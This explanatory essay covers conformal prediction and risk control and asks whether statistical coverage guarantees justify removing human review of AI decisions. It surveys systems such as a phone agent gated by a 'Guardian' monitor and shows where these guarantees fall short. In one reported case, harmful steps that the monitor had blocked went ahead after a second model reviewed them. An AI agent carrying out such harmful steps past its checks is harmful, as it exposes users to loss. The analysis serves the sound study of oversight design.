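# Can a statistical coverage guarantee justify removing human review?

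## What a coverage guarantee is and how it is computed

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that turn a predictive model's output into a set of possible answers. The user picks a probability in advance, such as 95%, and the set is guaranteed to contain the correct answer with at least that probability. Statisticians call this probability the set's coverage. The methods work with any model, from a linear regression to a large language model, and need only a modest number of past cases with known correct answers.

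Many organisations have a person review the output of such models before it takes effect, with the power to change or stop it. Review is slow and costs money, so a number that limits how often a system goes wrong looks like a reason to do less of it, at least where the model seems sure. Whether it is a good reason depends on exactly what the number limits, so the mathematics comes first.

For example, an insurer might receive 100,000 claims a month. For each claim, a model assigns a probability to each of four answers: pay in full, pay in part, refuse, or open a fraud investigation. The insurer has also kept 999 past claims with known correct answers out of the model's training data, and these form the calibration set. The insurer will tolerate an error level α of 5%.

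### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version of the method, has four steps (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*).

1. Choose a score that measures how badly an answer fits a case. For a model that outputs probabilities, a common choice is one minus the probability of the answer, so an answer with probability 0.9 scores 0.1.
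2. Score the correct answer of every calibration case. The insurer now has 999 numbers.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th as the threshold, where n is the number of calibration cases and the brackets mean rounding up. For the insurer this is 1,000 × 0.95, so the threshold is the 950th smallest score.
4. For a new case, score every possible answer and keep each one that scores at or below the threshold. The answers that remain are the prediction set.

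Suppose the 950th smallest score is 0.80. The set for a new claim then contains every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.20. If the model gives paying in full a probability of 0.91, the set contains only that answer. If it gives 0.55 to paying in full, 0.30 to paying in part and the remaining 0.15 to other answers, the set contains both paying in full and paying in part.

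The calibration claims have to stay out of training because a model fits the cases it learned from better than it fits new ones. If training claims were used for calibration, their scores would be too low, the threshold would be too strict, and the sets would miss the correct answer too often. An older version, full conformal prediction, avoids setting data aside by refitting the model for every candidate answer to every new case, which takes far too much computation for a large model.

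### Why the guarantee holds

The proof relies on one assumption, exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) defines random variables Z₁, …, Zₙ as exchangeable if every reordering of them has the same joint distribution, which means roughly that any order is as likely as any other. Independent draws from a single distribution meet this condition, and so do draws without replacement from a fixed pool. For example, if the insurer shuffles a year of claims and draws 999 for calibration and then one more, the 1,000 claims are exchangeable. The assumption fails if the insurer calibrates on last year's claims and a hurricane in March then changes the kinds of claims it receives.

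Tibshirani (2022), in *Advances and Challenges in Conformal Prediction*, gives perhaps the shortest version of the argument. The correct answer for the new claim has a score, although nobody knows it yet. This score and the 999 calibration scores make 1,000 in total, and we assume for now that no two are equal. Since every order is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The chance that it is among the 950 smallest is therefore 950 in 1,000.

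It remains to connect this rank to the threshold, which comes from the 999 calibration scores alone. If the new score lies below the 950th smallest calibration score, at most 949 calibration scores are smaller than it, so its rank among all 1,000 is 950 or better. If it lies above, at least 950 are smaller, and its rank is 951 or worse. So "among the 950 smallest of the 1,000" and "at or below the threshold" are the same event. And the correct answer enters the prediction set exactly when its score is at or below the threshold. In general:

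P(the set contains the correct answer) = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ / (n+1) ≥ 1 − α

Ties between scores can only raise the coverage probability. Without ties, it exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n+1), or a tenth of a percentage point for the insurer, so the method gives little more coverage than requested.

This property is called marginal coverage because the probability is an average over all new cases and over the random draw of the calibration set. For the insurer, the set misses the correct answer on about 5,000 of the 100,000 claims in an average month. Marginal coverage does not determine which claims those are, or whether they fall mostly on one kind of claimant.

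### What the guarantee does not need

The proof makes no assumptions about the quality of the model or the distribution of claims, which can have any shape and need not be known. The guarantee also holds for small samples, but the resulting set can be useless. With 18 calibration cases and α at 5%, step 3 calls for the 19th smallest of 18 scores, which does not exist. The convention, as Angelopoulos and colleagues explain in their textbook, is to treat the threshold as infinite, so coverage is perfect only because the set contains every possible answer.

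A bad model also produces large sets. It often gives low probability to the correct answer, which leads to high scores on the calibration set. High scores raise the threshold, so more answers enter each set. Angelopoulos and Bates consider the extreme case where the scores are random noise. Each set is then a random sample of the possible answers, large enough to reach the required coverage. If the insurer's scores were pure noise, each of the four answers would have about a 95% chance of entering the set. The average set would hold 3.8 answers, and fewer than one claim in 2,000 would have a set with exactly one answer.

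Real models show the same trade-off. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, had three language models debate multiple-choice questions with ten options each, pooled the probabilities the models stated, and calibrated a threshold separately for each subject. With α at 5%, the sets after the last round of debate contained the correct answer for 96.4% of law questions and 94.5% of mathematics questions. Coverage was similar in the two subjects, but the average set held 1.01 answers in mathematics and 6.91 in law.

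A coverage figure quoted without the sizes of the sets is therefore not evidence of a good model. The user chose the 95%, and any model can reach it if the data are exchangeable. The model's quality affects how many answers the sets must include to reach that level.

### Risk control

Some tasks require a measure of error other than whether the model missed the correct answer. For example, a model might have to mark which of the twenty damaged items in a burst-pipe claim the policy covers. The natural measure of failure is the share of covered items it overlooks, which can be anything between zero and one.

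Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the conformal method to losses of this kind. Let λ be a setting that makes the system more cautious as it rises; in the example, a higher λ marks more items as covered. The loss on each case must never increase when λ does, and it must have a known maximum, B. Write R̂(λ) for the average loss on the n calibration cases at setting λ. The method picks the smallest λ for which

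(n/(n+1))·R̂(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α

and at that setting the expected loss on a new case is at most α. This is what risk control means: choosing a threshold so that the expected value of a chosen loss stays below a limit.

The term B/(n+1) accounts for the new case, whose loss is unknown and so is assumed to be the maximum. The proof compares the chosen setting with an ideal one, the smallest λ at which the average loss over all n+1 cases, including the new one, is at most α. Because the formula assumes the maximum loss for the new case, the chosen setting is at least as cautious as the ideal one. The ideal setting depends only on the collection of n+1 cases, not on their order, so by exchangeability the new case's expected loss at that setting is the average over the collection, which is at most α. Extra caution cannot raise the loss, so the expected loss at the chosen setting is also at most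 α.

With 999 calibration claims, B equal to 1 and α at 5%, the insurer may accept an average calibration loss of about 4.9%. Split conformal prediction is the special case where the loss is 1 when the set misses the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The formula then allows 49 misses, which puts the threshold at the 950th smallest score, as before.

The guarantee depends on both conditions on the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct losses that sometimes rise with caution and whose expected value comes arbitrarily close to B, whatever α was chosen. B must also be known beforehand. This is trivial for a share between zero and one, but if the loss is a sum of money, B is the cost of the most expensive mistake the system could make.

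### The calibration set actually drawn

In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a model that outlines polyps in images of the gut, using 1,000 calibration images and a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%. The standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits exceeded 10%. Part of that spread is noise from the 781 images used to measure the loss, but part is real variation between calibration sets, which matters to anyone who has only one.

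Once the insurer has drawn its 999 claims and fixed its threshold, the true coverage is a definite number, which may not be 95%. If the claims are independent draws and the scores have no ties, this number varies across possible draws according to a Beta distribution with parameters 950 and 50, which has a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. True coverage is below 95% in slightly under half of draws. In a tenth of draws it is below about 94.1%, which means at least about 5,900 missed claims a month instead of the 5,000 the insurer had planned for.

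*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with a different kind of bound. The user chooses two numbers, α and δ, and the true risk is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. This calibration-conditional guarantee holds, with the stated confidence, for the one set actually drawn. The procedure computes an upper confidence bound on the risk at each setting of λ, then picks the smallest λ for which the bound is below α at that setting and every larger one.

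The simplest such bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on how far an average can stray from its expected value. For a loss between 0 and 1, it requires the average calibration loss to be below

α − √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

With δ at 10%, the insurer has to subtract 3.4 percentage points from its 5%, which leaves 1.6%. That allows 16 misses among 999 claims, where the conformal rule allowed 49, and moves the threshold from the 950th smallest score to the 983rd. Bates and colleagues offer this formula only as an illustration. When the loss is either 0 or 1, they recommend an exact binomial calculation, which allows the insurer 40 misses and puts the threshold at the 959th smallest score.

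Nine places in the ranking is a small loss. An organisation deciding whether to stop checking cases will use one threshold, perhaps for months, so the high-confidence bound is closer to what it needs than the bound on the average. The proof by Bates and colleagues requires a slightly stronger assumption than the conformal methods do, namely independent draws from one distribution rather than only exchangeability.

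### Where the methods come from

Bates and colleagues trace their approach to the tolerance regions of the 1940s, which contain a given share of a population with a given confidence. Angelopoulos and Bates trace a second root of conformal prediction to Vladimir Vovk's years as a student of the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov in Moscow. Kolmogorov was interested in what makes a finite sequence random. In a long string of 0s with a single 1, the 1 is easier to point to than any particular 0. This idea of an element that stands out from the rest later became the conformal score.

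Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed the framework between 1996 and 1999. The split version followed in 2002, in work with Harris Papadopoulos and Kostas Proedrou. Glenn Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" in December 2003, while he and Vovk were writing *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. The book, with Gammerman as a third author, appeared in 2005 and remains the classic reference. The subject stayed fairly small until Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman introduced it to American statisticians in the 2010s. In 2022, Tibshirani referred to thousands of new papers in machine learning since 2020. This recent work includes risk-controlling prediction sets, conformal risk control, and the idea of using a prediction set to decide when a machine may act alone.

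### From a set to a decision

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) points out that some further mechanism has to turn a prediction set into a single action. The simplest is an accept-or-escalate rule, under which the system acts on the set if it contains exactly one answer and otherwise sends the case to a person.

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built such a rule for robots that take spoken or written instructions. A robot told to put the bowl in the microwave may find two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. A language model proposes several next steps and gives each a probability, and conformal prediction shortens the list. If one step remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, the robot shows them to a person, who picks the right one or halts the robot if none is right.

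Ren and colleagues prove that the robot completes its task in at least the chosen share of scenarios. The guarantee is calibration-conditional, and in practice they use 400 calibration scenarios and 99% confidence. The one-line proof assumes that the person always chooses correctly. The robot can then fail only when the set lacks the correct step, and the coverage guarantee limits how often that happens. The guarantee on completed tasks therefore depends on a reliable person handling every case where the set contains more than one option.

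Wang and colleagues use the same rule for their debating models and also send cases with an empty set to full manual review. Empty sets appear when the model is so accurate on the calibration cases that the threshold becomes very strict. In mathematics, with α at 10%, an answer needed a probability of about 0.87 to enter the set, and the average set held 0.98 answers, so some sets were empty.

The insurer pays a claim without human review if its set holds only "pay in full", and sends a claim with two or three possible answers to an adjuster along with the short list. The automation rate is the share of claims on which the system acts without human review. α does not determine this rate, which depends on how sharply the model separates the answers. When Wang and colleagues stopped each debate at the first single-answer set, with α at 5%, 98.2% of mathematics questions but only 6.2% of law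 questions reached such a set. They note that the coverage guarantee does not apply to stopping early in this way. They also state that coverage averages over sets of every size, so a 95% guarantee does not mean that 95% of single-answer sets are right.

The conformal step also does little to pick out the doubtful cases. In 586 of 4,158 test questions, all three models ended up agreeing on a wrong answer. In 81.9% of those, the final prediction set held more than one option, so the question would have gone to a person. Plain cut-offs on the models' stated probabilities flagged between 79.4% and 80.0% of them. The doubtful cases are identified mainly by the models' own confidence, and calibration adds a cut-off with a provable property.

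## The argument for acting without review, and systems built on it

The insurer now has a rule that pays some claims automatically and sends the rest to an adjuster. Whether anyone should still check the automatic payments is a separate question. The guarantee is a mathematical fact about a threshold, while the decision to stop checking affects real claimants, so the step from one to the other needs further premises. Papers that propose such rules rarely list them. In its strongest form the argument has six:

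1. The error that the guarantee bounds is the error that matters in unreviewed cases.
2. A bound on the average error is acceptable for the people and groups affected, even if some of them bear more errors than others.
3. New cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases.
4. They remain exchangeable after review ends.
5. At the chosen error level, even the severe losses are acceptable.
6. Human review adds nothing else that is worth its cost.

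Therefore the organisation may let the system act without human review on every case that the rule accepts.

If premises 1, 3 and 4 are true, the bound holds for the unreviewed cases and will continue to hold. By premises 2 and 5, errors at that rate are tolerable no matter who suffers them or how bad the worst ones are. By premise 6, there is no other reason to keep the reviewer.

The argument does not require a perfect system, because human reviewers make mistakes too. An organisation that has never measured its reviewers' error rate may already have one above 5%. Reviewers also still handle the cases that are hard for the model, and have more time for each.

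Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, come close to stating the argument for acting without review. They write that automation does not free experts from any task if they must review every output, but that the organisation risks accepting bad answers if they review none. They propose having experts grade a sample of answers before launch, then using the grades to determine which later answers the system may release without review.

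The method uses one model to write an answer and a second to score it. If the answer falls short of the passing score, the first model tries again, up to a maximum number of attempts. For each combination of passing score and maximum attempts, an exact binomial test on the experts' grades checks whether the error rate among released answers is below the organisation's limit. The method corrects for testing many combinations at once, then picks the approved one with the highest automation rate. On questions about financial reports, with a limit of 5%, the average automation rate rose from 2.50% to 24.17% as experts graded more answers, so even at the higher rate about three quarters of the questions still went to a person. About 1.20% of the released answers were wrong.

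### Why the argument attracts

Part of the appeal is that the limit is an explicit number. A claims director, a regulator and a consumer group can argue about whether 5% is too high, which is difficult if they are told only that the system is careful. The theorems also hold for any model, so the insurer can buy one whose workings the vendor keeps secret and calibrate it on the insurer's own claims.

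The insurer can also set the limit before the system goes live. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026), which concerns groups of language models that confer before acting, presents this as the main benefit. The user sets a budget for wrong actions, and the method turns it into a rule for when to act or defer. The resulting decisions are hardly better than those made with ordinary confidence cut-offs. On one dataset, two kinds of cut-off, tuned to the same automation rate of 75.5%, were only 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points less accurate. But someone had to search for those cut-offs on each task, and they were not linked to a budget in advance.

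The usual alternative to a calibrated threshold is to let the system act whenever its stated confidence exceeds a fixed level, such as 90%. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tested this rule on language models that predicted which of two texts people would prefer. For summaries of Reddit posts, the target was for the model to agree with the majority of human annotators on at least 90% of the pairs it judged. The rule trusted GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, whenever its confidence was at least 90%. GPT-4 was overconfident, so the rule met the target in only 42.0% of runs over 1,000 random splits of the data. For chatbot answers, with a target and cut-off of 85%, it succeeded in 0.1% of runs.

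A more careful approach is to use labelled data and choose the most lenient cut-off that meets the target on 500 calibration cases. With GPT-4 as the judge, the chosen cut-off met the target on new cases in 47.5% of runs on the summaries and 54.4% on the chatbot answers. Rates near one half are expected, because a cut-off that only just meets the target on one sample has roughly even odds of missing it on the next. Jung and colleagues' method adds a margin for sampling error. It guarantees success in at least 90% of runs, and it achieved 90.8% on the summaries and 91.0% on the chatbot answers.

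### Judging texts and selecting answers

Jung and colleagues begin with someone who needs to compare a million pairs of texts, far too many for human annotators. They give a calibration-conditional guarantee that the model agrees with people at the chosen rate among the pairs it judges. As with risk-controlling prediction sets, the method loosens its threshold only as far as an upper confidence bound on the error allows. In this case, it lowers a confidence cut-off, and the error is the rate at which the model disagrees with people on the pairs it judges.

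To measure confidence better, the system prompts the model several times with examples of different annotators' preferences and averages the results. If a cheaper model's confidence is too low, the pair goes to a stronger model, and if the strongest model's confidence is also too low, the pair stays unjudged. "Escalate" in the title therefore means sending the pair to a stronger model, not to a person. On the chatbot answers, the system judged 63.2% of pairs and agreed with people on 85.8% of those. GPT-4 agreed with people on 78.5% when it judged every pair. Human annotators also agreed less with each other on the pairs that the system left unjudged.

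In *Conformal Alignment*, Gui, Jin and Ren (2024) select the outputs from a finished batch that are good enough to use. In one of their examples, a hospital uses a model to draft reports on chest X-rays. They first train a small model to predict a draft's quality. For each new draft, they count the bad calibration drafts whose predicted quality is at least as high, add one, and divide by the number of calibration drafts plus one. The result is called a conformal p-value, and a small value means that bad drafts rarely score so well.

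The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard statistical rule, then selects the drafts. With m new drafts, it finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m, and selects the k drafts with the smallest p-values. The guarantee limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected drafts that are not good enough. Unlike the guarantee of Jung and colleagues, it holds on average over draws of the calibration set.

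The number of outputs that pass depends heavily on the model. On trivia questions with α at 5%, Gui and colleagues could select about half of the acceptable answers from LLaMA-2-13B-chat, a small open model from Meta, but almost none from the weaker OPT-13B. They call their system an automated pipeline for safe deployment, in which selected outputs are ready for immediate use and human experts can evaluate the rest. In the X-ray example, however, a doctor still makes the clinical decision from the selected report, so the pipeline removes only the check of the report itself.

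Both papers have many successors. For language-model judges, *SCOPE* (2026) bounds the average error rate among accepted verdicts, and *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) sends doubtful cases through a second mode of evaluation so the system declines fewer. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends the guarantee from pairs to larger sets of candidates.

In a later test, the original method missed its promised success rate on two of four datasets. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) repeats the experiment of Jung and colleagues with newer models and an improved measure of confidence. The promised rate was again 90%. The system reached 94.8% and 92.7% on two datasets, but only 79.2% on the Reddit summaries and 51.6% on a fourth dataset. Measured agreement on a finite test set is noisy, which may explain part of the shortfall.

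Methods for selecting outputs have moved from batches towards continuous use. *ACS* (2025) finds more of the acceptable answers under the same error limit, and *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (2025) handles answers that arrive one after another. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) adapts the idea to deciding which machine-made data labels to keep. *Denoised Conformal Alignment for Reliable Selection of Conditional Average Treatment Effect Predictions* (2026) applies it to predictions of how much a treatment helps a given kind of person, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples.

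### Phones, X-rays and repair bills

In other systems the output is an action or a decision about a person. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) controls an agent that operates a phone. *CRC-Router* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) decides which findings on a chest X-ray need a second look. *Conformalized prescriptive machine learning for uncertainty-aware automated decision making* (Haas and Hüllermeier, 2024) studies "goodwill" requests at BMW, in which customers ask it to help pay for a repair after the warranty has ended. The results of all three papers come from simulated or past cases, not live use.

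| | Phone actions | X-ray findings | Goodwill requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Feng and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Haas and Hüllermeier |
| What counts as an error | A harmful step that the phone carries out | A wrong reading that the system accepts | A payment that differs from the past human decision |
| Limit | 5% of all steps | 5% of all cases, for each finding | None set in advance |
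| Test data | 1,075 steps | About 28,000 X-rays | 1,540 requests |
| Automation rate | 89.95% | 91.3% on average | About 70% |
| Realised error | 2.42% of all steps | 3.9% of all cases on average | About 2% of automated requests |

A phone agent taps, types and swipes on its user's behalf, so a mistake can send money to the wrong person or give an app access to private photos. In Feng and colleagues' system, a model called the Guardian gives each proposed step a risk score between 0 and 1, and the step proceeds if its score is at or below a threshold. Conformal risk control sets this threshold as high as the limit on expected loss allows, where the loss is 1 for each harmful step that proceeds and 0 for every other step.

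Another model, the Diagnostician, handles the blocked steps. It can abort the task, prompt the agent to reconsider, or prompt the user to confirm, as it did when the agent was about to make a one-tap purchase in an app store. Many blocked steps therefore never reach a person.

One experiment shows why a fixed cut-off is hard to interpret. The Guardian normally compares each step with the user's original instruction and treats on-screen text as untrusted. At a cut-off of 0.7, the harmful steps it let through made up 1.30% of all steps with this safeguard on and 5.58% with it off. Calibration compensated for the weaker Guardian by lowering the cut-off from 0.952 to 0.378, which kept the figure at 4.19%.

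The 2.42% in the table counts only steps that the Guardian approved. When Feng and colleagues also counted steps that went ahead after the Diagnostician examined them, the automation rate rose to 93.30% and harmful steps rose to 5.67% of the total, above the limit. Both results use the same threshold and a test set of 1,075 steps. If it was the same set, the Diagnostician let through 36 more steps, 35 of them harmful. The guarantee covers only the Guardian's threshold, not anything that happens after it.

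Feng and colleagues also tested the system on 150 harmful tasks that people had written independently of the calibration data. The guarantee does not apply to these tasks. The system carried out 79.80% of steps, and 4.37% of all steps were harmful and carried out. The team identified harmful steps using a language model that it had checked against human labels.

They describe the error limit as a "deployable knob" and say that setting it to 1% ensures that, on average, at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. The guarantee actually bounds harmful actions as a share of all proposed steps. They present the system as a step towards autonomous, provably safe agents.

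The X-ray system considers 14 possible findings, such as a hernia or fluid around the lung. Five image classifiers give a probability for each one. A small network estimates the chance that the reading is wrong, using the average probability and several signs of doubt, including how much the classifiers disagree and how unusual the image is. Conformal risk control sets a separate threshold for each finding. If the estimate is below the threshold, the system accepts the reading. Otherwise, it sends the case to a stronger model, another agent or a human expert.

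If the system accepted every reading, 9.2% would be wrong on average. An ordinary confidence cut-off with about the same automation rate as the calibrated system reduced this to 4.5%, but kept only seven of the 14 findings within the limit. The calibrated system kept 13 within the limit, all except pneumothorax (collapsed lung), which had an error rate of 5.9%. With about 14,000 X-rays for calibration and 28,000 for testing, chance would rarely push the error rate that far over the limit if the images were independent. But some patients contributed several images, which makes the effective samples smaller. For four findings, the calibrated system escalated almost no readings because fewer than 5% were wrong to begin with.

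Li and colleagues also applied their method to MedRAX, an agent that interprets chest X-rays and can decide for itself when to escalate. On a second collection of X-rays, MedRAX alone accepted 65.6% of readings, and wrong accepted readings made up 20.9% of all readings. With the calibrated thresholds, it accepted 68.4%, and this error rate fell to 4.6%. With MedRAX's own classifier on the first collection, the average error rate was 4.8%, just inside the limit, but seven of the 14 findings exceeded it. Li and colleagues conclude that their results support using the method to deploy medical AI under an explicit risk limit.

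Haas, who works for BMW, and Hüllermeier deliberately offer no guarantee. They had 15,397 past requests, each with the share of the repair bill that a human expert had decided BMW should pay, in steps of 10%. One model predicts whether BMW will pay nothing, part or all of the bill. If it predicts part, a second model predicts the percentage. Each model produces a conformal set or interval, and a request goes to a human expert if either result is too wide or the set is empty. They tried 1,000 random combinations of error levels and size limits and plotted accuracy against the automation rate, so that a manager could choose a point on the curve.

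At about 70% automation, accuracy was 98% for both labour and parts, compared with 92% and 90% when the system decided every request. These figures are probably slightly optimistic, because the combinations were chosen for their results on the test requests. With the size limits held fixed, a higher conformal error level made the automated decisions more accurate, because more requests had an empty prediction set and went to a person. The setting for labour costs used an error level of 37% for the first model, far above the usual 5% or 10%. Haas and Hüllermeier suggest adjusting the level to the number of staff available. They expect companies to automate the clear cases first and leave the difficult ones to people.

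### What the papers assume

These papers state premise 3, the exchangeability of calibration cases and new ones, more openly than their other assumptions. Feng and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Gui and colleagues require it, while Jung and colleagues and Cho and Sun make the stronger assumption of independent draws. To test a departure from exchangeability, Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from one group of chatbots and tested on answers from others, and they still met the target in more than 90% of runs. Feng and colleagues expect apps and phones to change, so they give more weight to calibration data from the apps that people currently use, but they do not claim that the exact guarantee still holds after this adjustment.

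Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, identified a common situation in which results are not independent. A model judges whether AI agents completed their tasks, and many agents attempt the same task, so their results are correlated. On one dataset with an error limit of 20%, the standard calculation allowed the judge to decide 98% of cases. But when the team resampled whole tasks, the error exceeded the limit in 17.5% of resamples, compared with the promised 5%. Their own method resamples tasks when setting the threshold. With an error limit of 10%, it let a small trained judge reject 30% of attempts at tool-use tasks and 59% of attempts at web tasks without human review. Gan and colleagues call this human work "provably removed", but acknowledge that the method is approximate and has no finite-sample proof.

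Premise 4, that new cases stay exchangeable after review ends, gets much less attention. Cho and Sun assume that the two models and the way they run stay fixed after calibration, and they draw every task from the same distribution. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) updates the calibration data as correct answers to earlier cases become known, but this works only if someone or something keeps supplying those answers.

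The researchers all choose which error to bound, as premise 1 requires, but they choose differently. Jung and colleagues, Gui and colleagues, and Cho and Sun bound the error rate among automated cases. Feng and colleagues and Li and colleagues bound automated errors as a share of all cases. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026), which presents a system for sorting security alerts, also uses the share of all cases, and notes that its guarantee does not control the error rate among automated decisions.

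Li and colleagues go furthest in addressing premise 2, the fairness of averages. They calibrate each finding separately, but not each group of patients. Haas and Hüllermeier considered calibrating separately for refusals, partial payments and full payments, but saw no need to. Their system automates refusals most readily, which they regard as a possible advantage because refusals carry the least financial risk for the company.

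These systems mostly handle the severity of errors (premise 5) through a yes-or-no definition of error. In the phone system, a harmful step counts as one error whether it reveals a single photo or empties a bank account. Gui and colleagues accept an X-ray report if at least 12 of its 14 findings match the radiologist's, regardless of which ones don't.

None of these papers argues for premise 6. They treat review mainly as a source of correct labels and as a cost. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) recommends conformal prediction to control how much an agent does alone, but it also sorts tasks by regulatory risk. An agent may draft a routine incident summary without approval, but a person must confirm a severity rating that triggers a mandatory report to the authorities.

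## Which errors the guarantee bounds

According to Premise 1, the guarantee bounds the error that matters in unreviewed cases. For the insurer, that error is the share of automated claims that get the wrong answer, since no adjuster will see those claims. Split conformal prediction instead bounds the chance that a prediction set lacks the correct answer, averaged over all claims, including those an adjuster handles.

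### From missed answers to wrong decisions

Suppose a claim's set misses the correct answer. If the set contains exactly one answer, the system acts on it and the decision is wrong. If the set is empty or contains several answers, the claim goes to an adjuster, who can still get it right. The guarantee limits the combined share of claims in these two cases to at most α, so the joint error rate, which is the share in the first case alone, is also at most α.

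*Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* measures how often prediction sets miss the correct answer and how many of those misses become wrong automatic decisions. In this system, a language model names the attack technique behind a security alert, and the alert goes to an analyst unless its set contains exactly one technique. For one model, with α at 5%, the sets missed the correct technique on 4.11% of alerts: 2.95% of alerts got a wrong automatic decision, and the other 1.16% went to an analyst. With α at 20%, the sets missed on 21.97% of alerts, but all of those went to an analyst because the higher α made the threshold stricter and left doubtful alerts with empty sets. α is therefore only an upper limit on the joint error rate, the share of all alerts that are decided automatically and wrongly, and the actual rate can be far lower.

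The joint error rate still measures errors against all claims. A claim adds to it only if the system automates the claim and gets it wrong, so

joint error rate = automation rate × error rate among automated cases

A joint limit of 5% allows the insurer 5,000 wrong automated claims a month, no matter how many of the 100,000 claims it automates. A 5% limit on the error rate among automated claims allows fewer errors when the insurer automates fewer claims.

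| Claims automated | Wrong claims allowed by a 5% joint limit | The same, as a share of automated claims | Wrong claims allowed by a 5% limit among automated claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 5,000 | 6.25% | 4,000 |
| 20,000 | 5,000 | 25% | 1,000 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 100% | 250 |

In the last row, the system can be wrong every time it acts and still meet the joint limit. A system that never acts also meets this limit.

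One fairly extreme case in the security experiments involved alerts from internet-connected devices, with α set at 5%. The model Gemma-2 9B gave a wrong automatic answer on 3.6% of all alerts and a correct one on 6.3%. This met the joint limit, but about 36% of the automatic answers were wrong. With the same data and limit, LLaMA-3 8B was wrong on 0.1% of alerts and right on 95.9%, so only about one in a thousand of its automatic answers was wrong.

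The gap is smaller when a system automates most cases, but the error rate among accepted cases can still exceed the advertised limit. When Li and colleagues applied their calibrated thresholds to MedRAX, wrong accepted readings made up 4.6% of all readings, within the 5% limit, but 6.7% of accepted readings.

One remedy is to require a minimum automation rate as well. If the joint error rate is at most α and the system automates at least a share ρ of cases, then the error rate among automated cases is at most α/ρ. With α at 5% and ρ at 80%, the bound is 6.25%, and at least 75% of all cases get a correct automatic decision.

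The insurer can check the automation rate without knowing any correct answers, by counting the claims that the rule accepts. If the rule accepts 80% of 10,000 new claims, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true automation rate above 78.9% with 90% confidence, which raises the 6.25% to about 6.3%. The joint limit holds on average over calibration sets, while the minimum automation rate holds with 90% confidence for the one threshold in use. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) bounds the error among accepted cases and the acceptance rate together, at a single confidence level.

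The measured error rate also depends on how finely the organisation defines the answers. The security paper proves that, for a fixed model, every error either becomes a wrong automatic decision, is sent to a person, or is hidden by a category so broad that the wrong answer counts as right. If the insurer merged "pay in full" and "pay in part" into "pay", its error rate would fall, but claimants would still receive the wrong amounts. In the paper's test, merging subtypes of attacks into four categories hid errors on only about two alerts in 100,000. The size of the effect depends on which answers the model confuses.

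### Why higher coverage is not enough

Asking for 99% coverage instead of 95% might not fix the insurer's problem. In *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, Jin and Candès (2022) tested different coverage levels on a search for HIV drugs, using a dataset in which only 3% of the molecules were active. They built a prediction set for each molecule and selected those whose set contained only the answer "active". The sets had almost exactly the promised coverage, but about 80% of the selected molecules were inactive at 90% coverage, and more than 35% were still inactive at 99%.

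This happens because active molecules are rare. At 90% coverage, the sets missed the true label for about 10% of molecules. In this experiment, every miss was an inactive molecule whose set contained only "active", so the rule selected it. Even if the rule also found every active molecule, it would select about ten inactive ones for every three active ones. The insurer could have the same problem with fraud. If 1% of claims are fraudulent and the sets miss the true label for 5% of claims, most of the fraud investigations the system opens could be into honest claimants.

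Jin and Candès instead calibrate the selection itself, using a method called conformal selection, which Gui and colleagues apply to X-ray reports. For the insurer, a new claim has a small conformal p-value when few of the calibration claims that the system got wrong looked at least as safe as the new one.

For any number t, the joint probability that a claim's p-value is at most t and the system would get the claim wrong is at most t. Jin and Candès give an example in which more than 9% of the bad cases have a p-value of 5% or less, which could not happen with an ordinary p-value. So if the insurer automates every claim with a p-value of at most 5%, the guarantee limits only the probability that a claim is both automated and wrong, to 5%.

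The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure uses the same p-values to limit the false discovery rate. Among m new claims, the expected number that are wrong and have a p-value of at most t is at most tm. To select k claims, the procedure sets t to αk/m, so the expected number of wrong ones is at most about αk, which is a share α of the k selected. This is only a sketch, because k depends on the data, which the full proof has to account for.

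The difference is large when few claims are automated. Under the joint limit, the insurer automates a claim if at most 49 wrong calibration claims looked at least as safe as it does. Under the limit on false discoveries, the maximum is 39 if the procedure selects 80,000 of the month's 100,000 claims, and 9 if it selects 20,000.

The false discovery rate is close to the error rate among automated cases when batches are large, but it can differ when they are small, because a batch with no selected cases counts as having an error rate of zero. A rule that selects nothing in 19 of every 20 batches and only wrong cases in the other has a false discovery rate of 5%, although every decision it automates is wrong.

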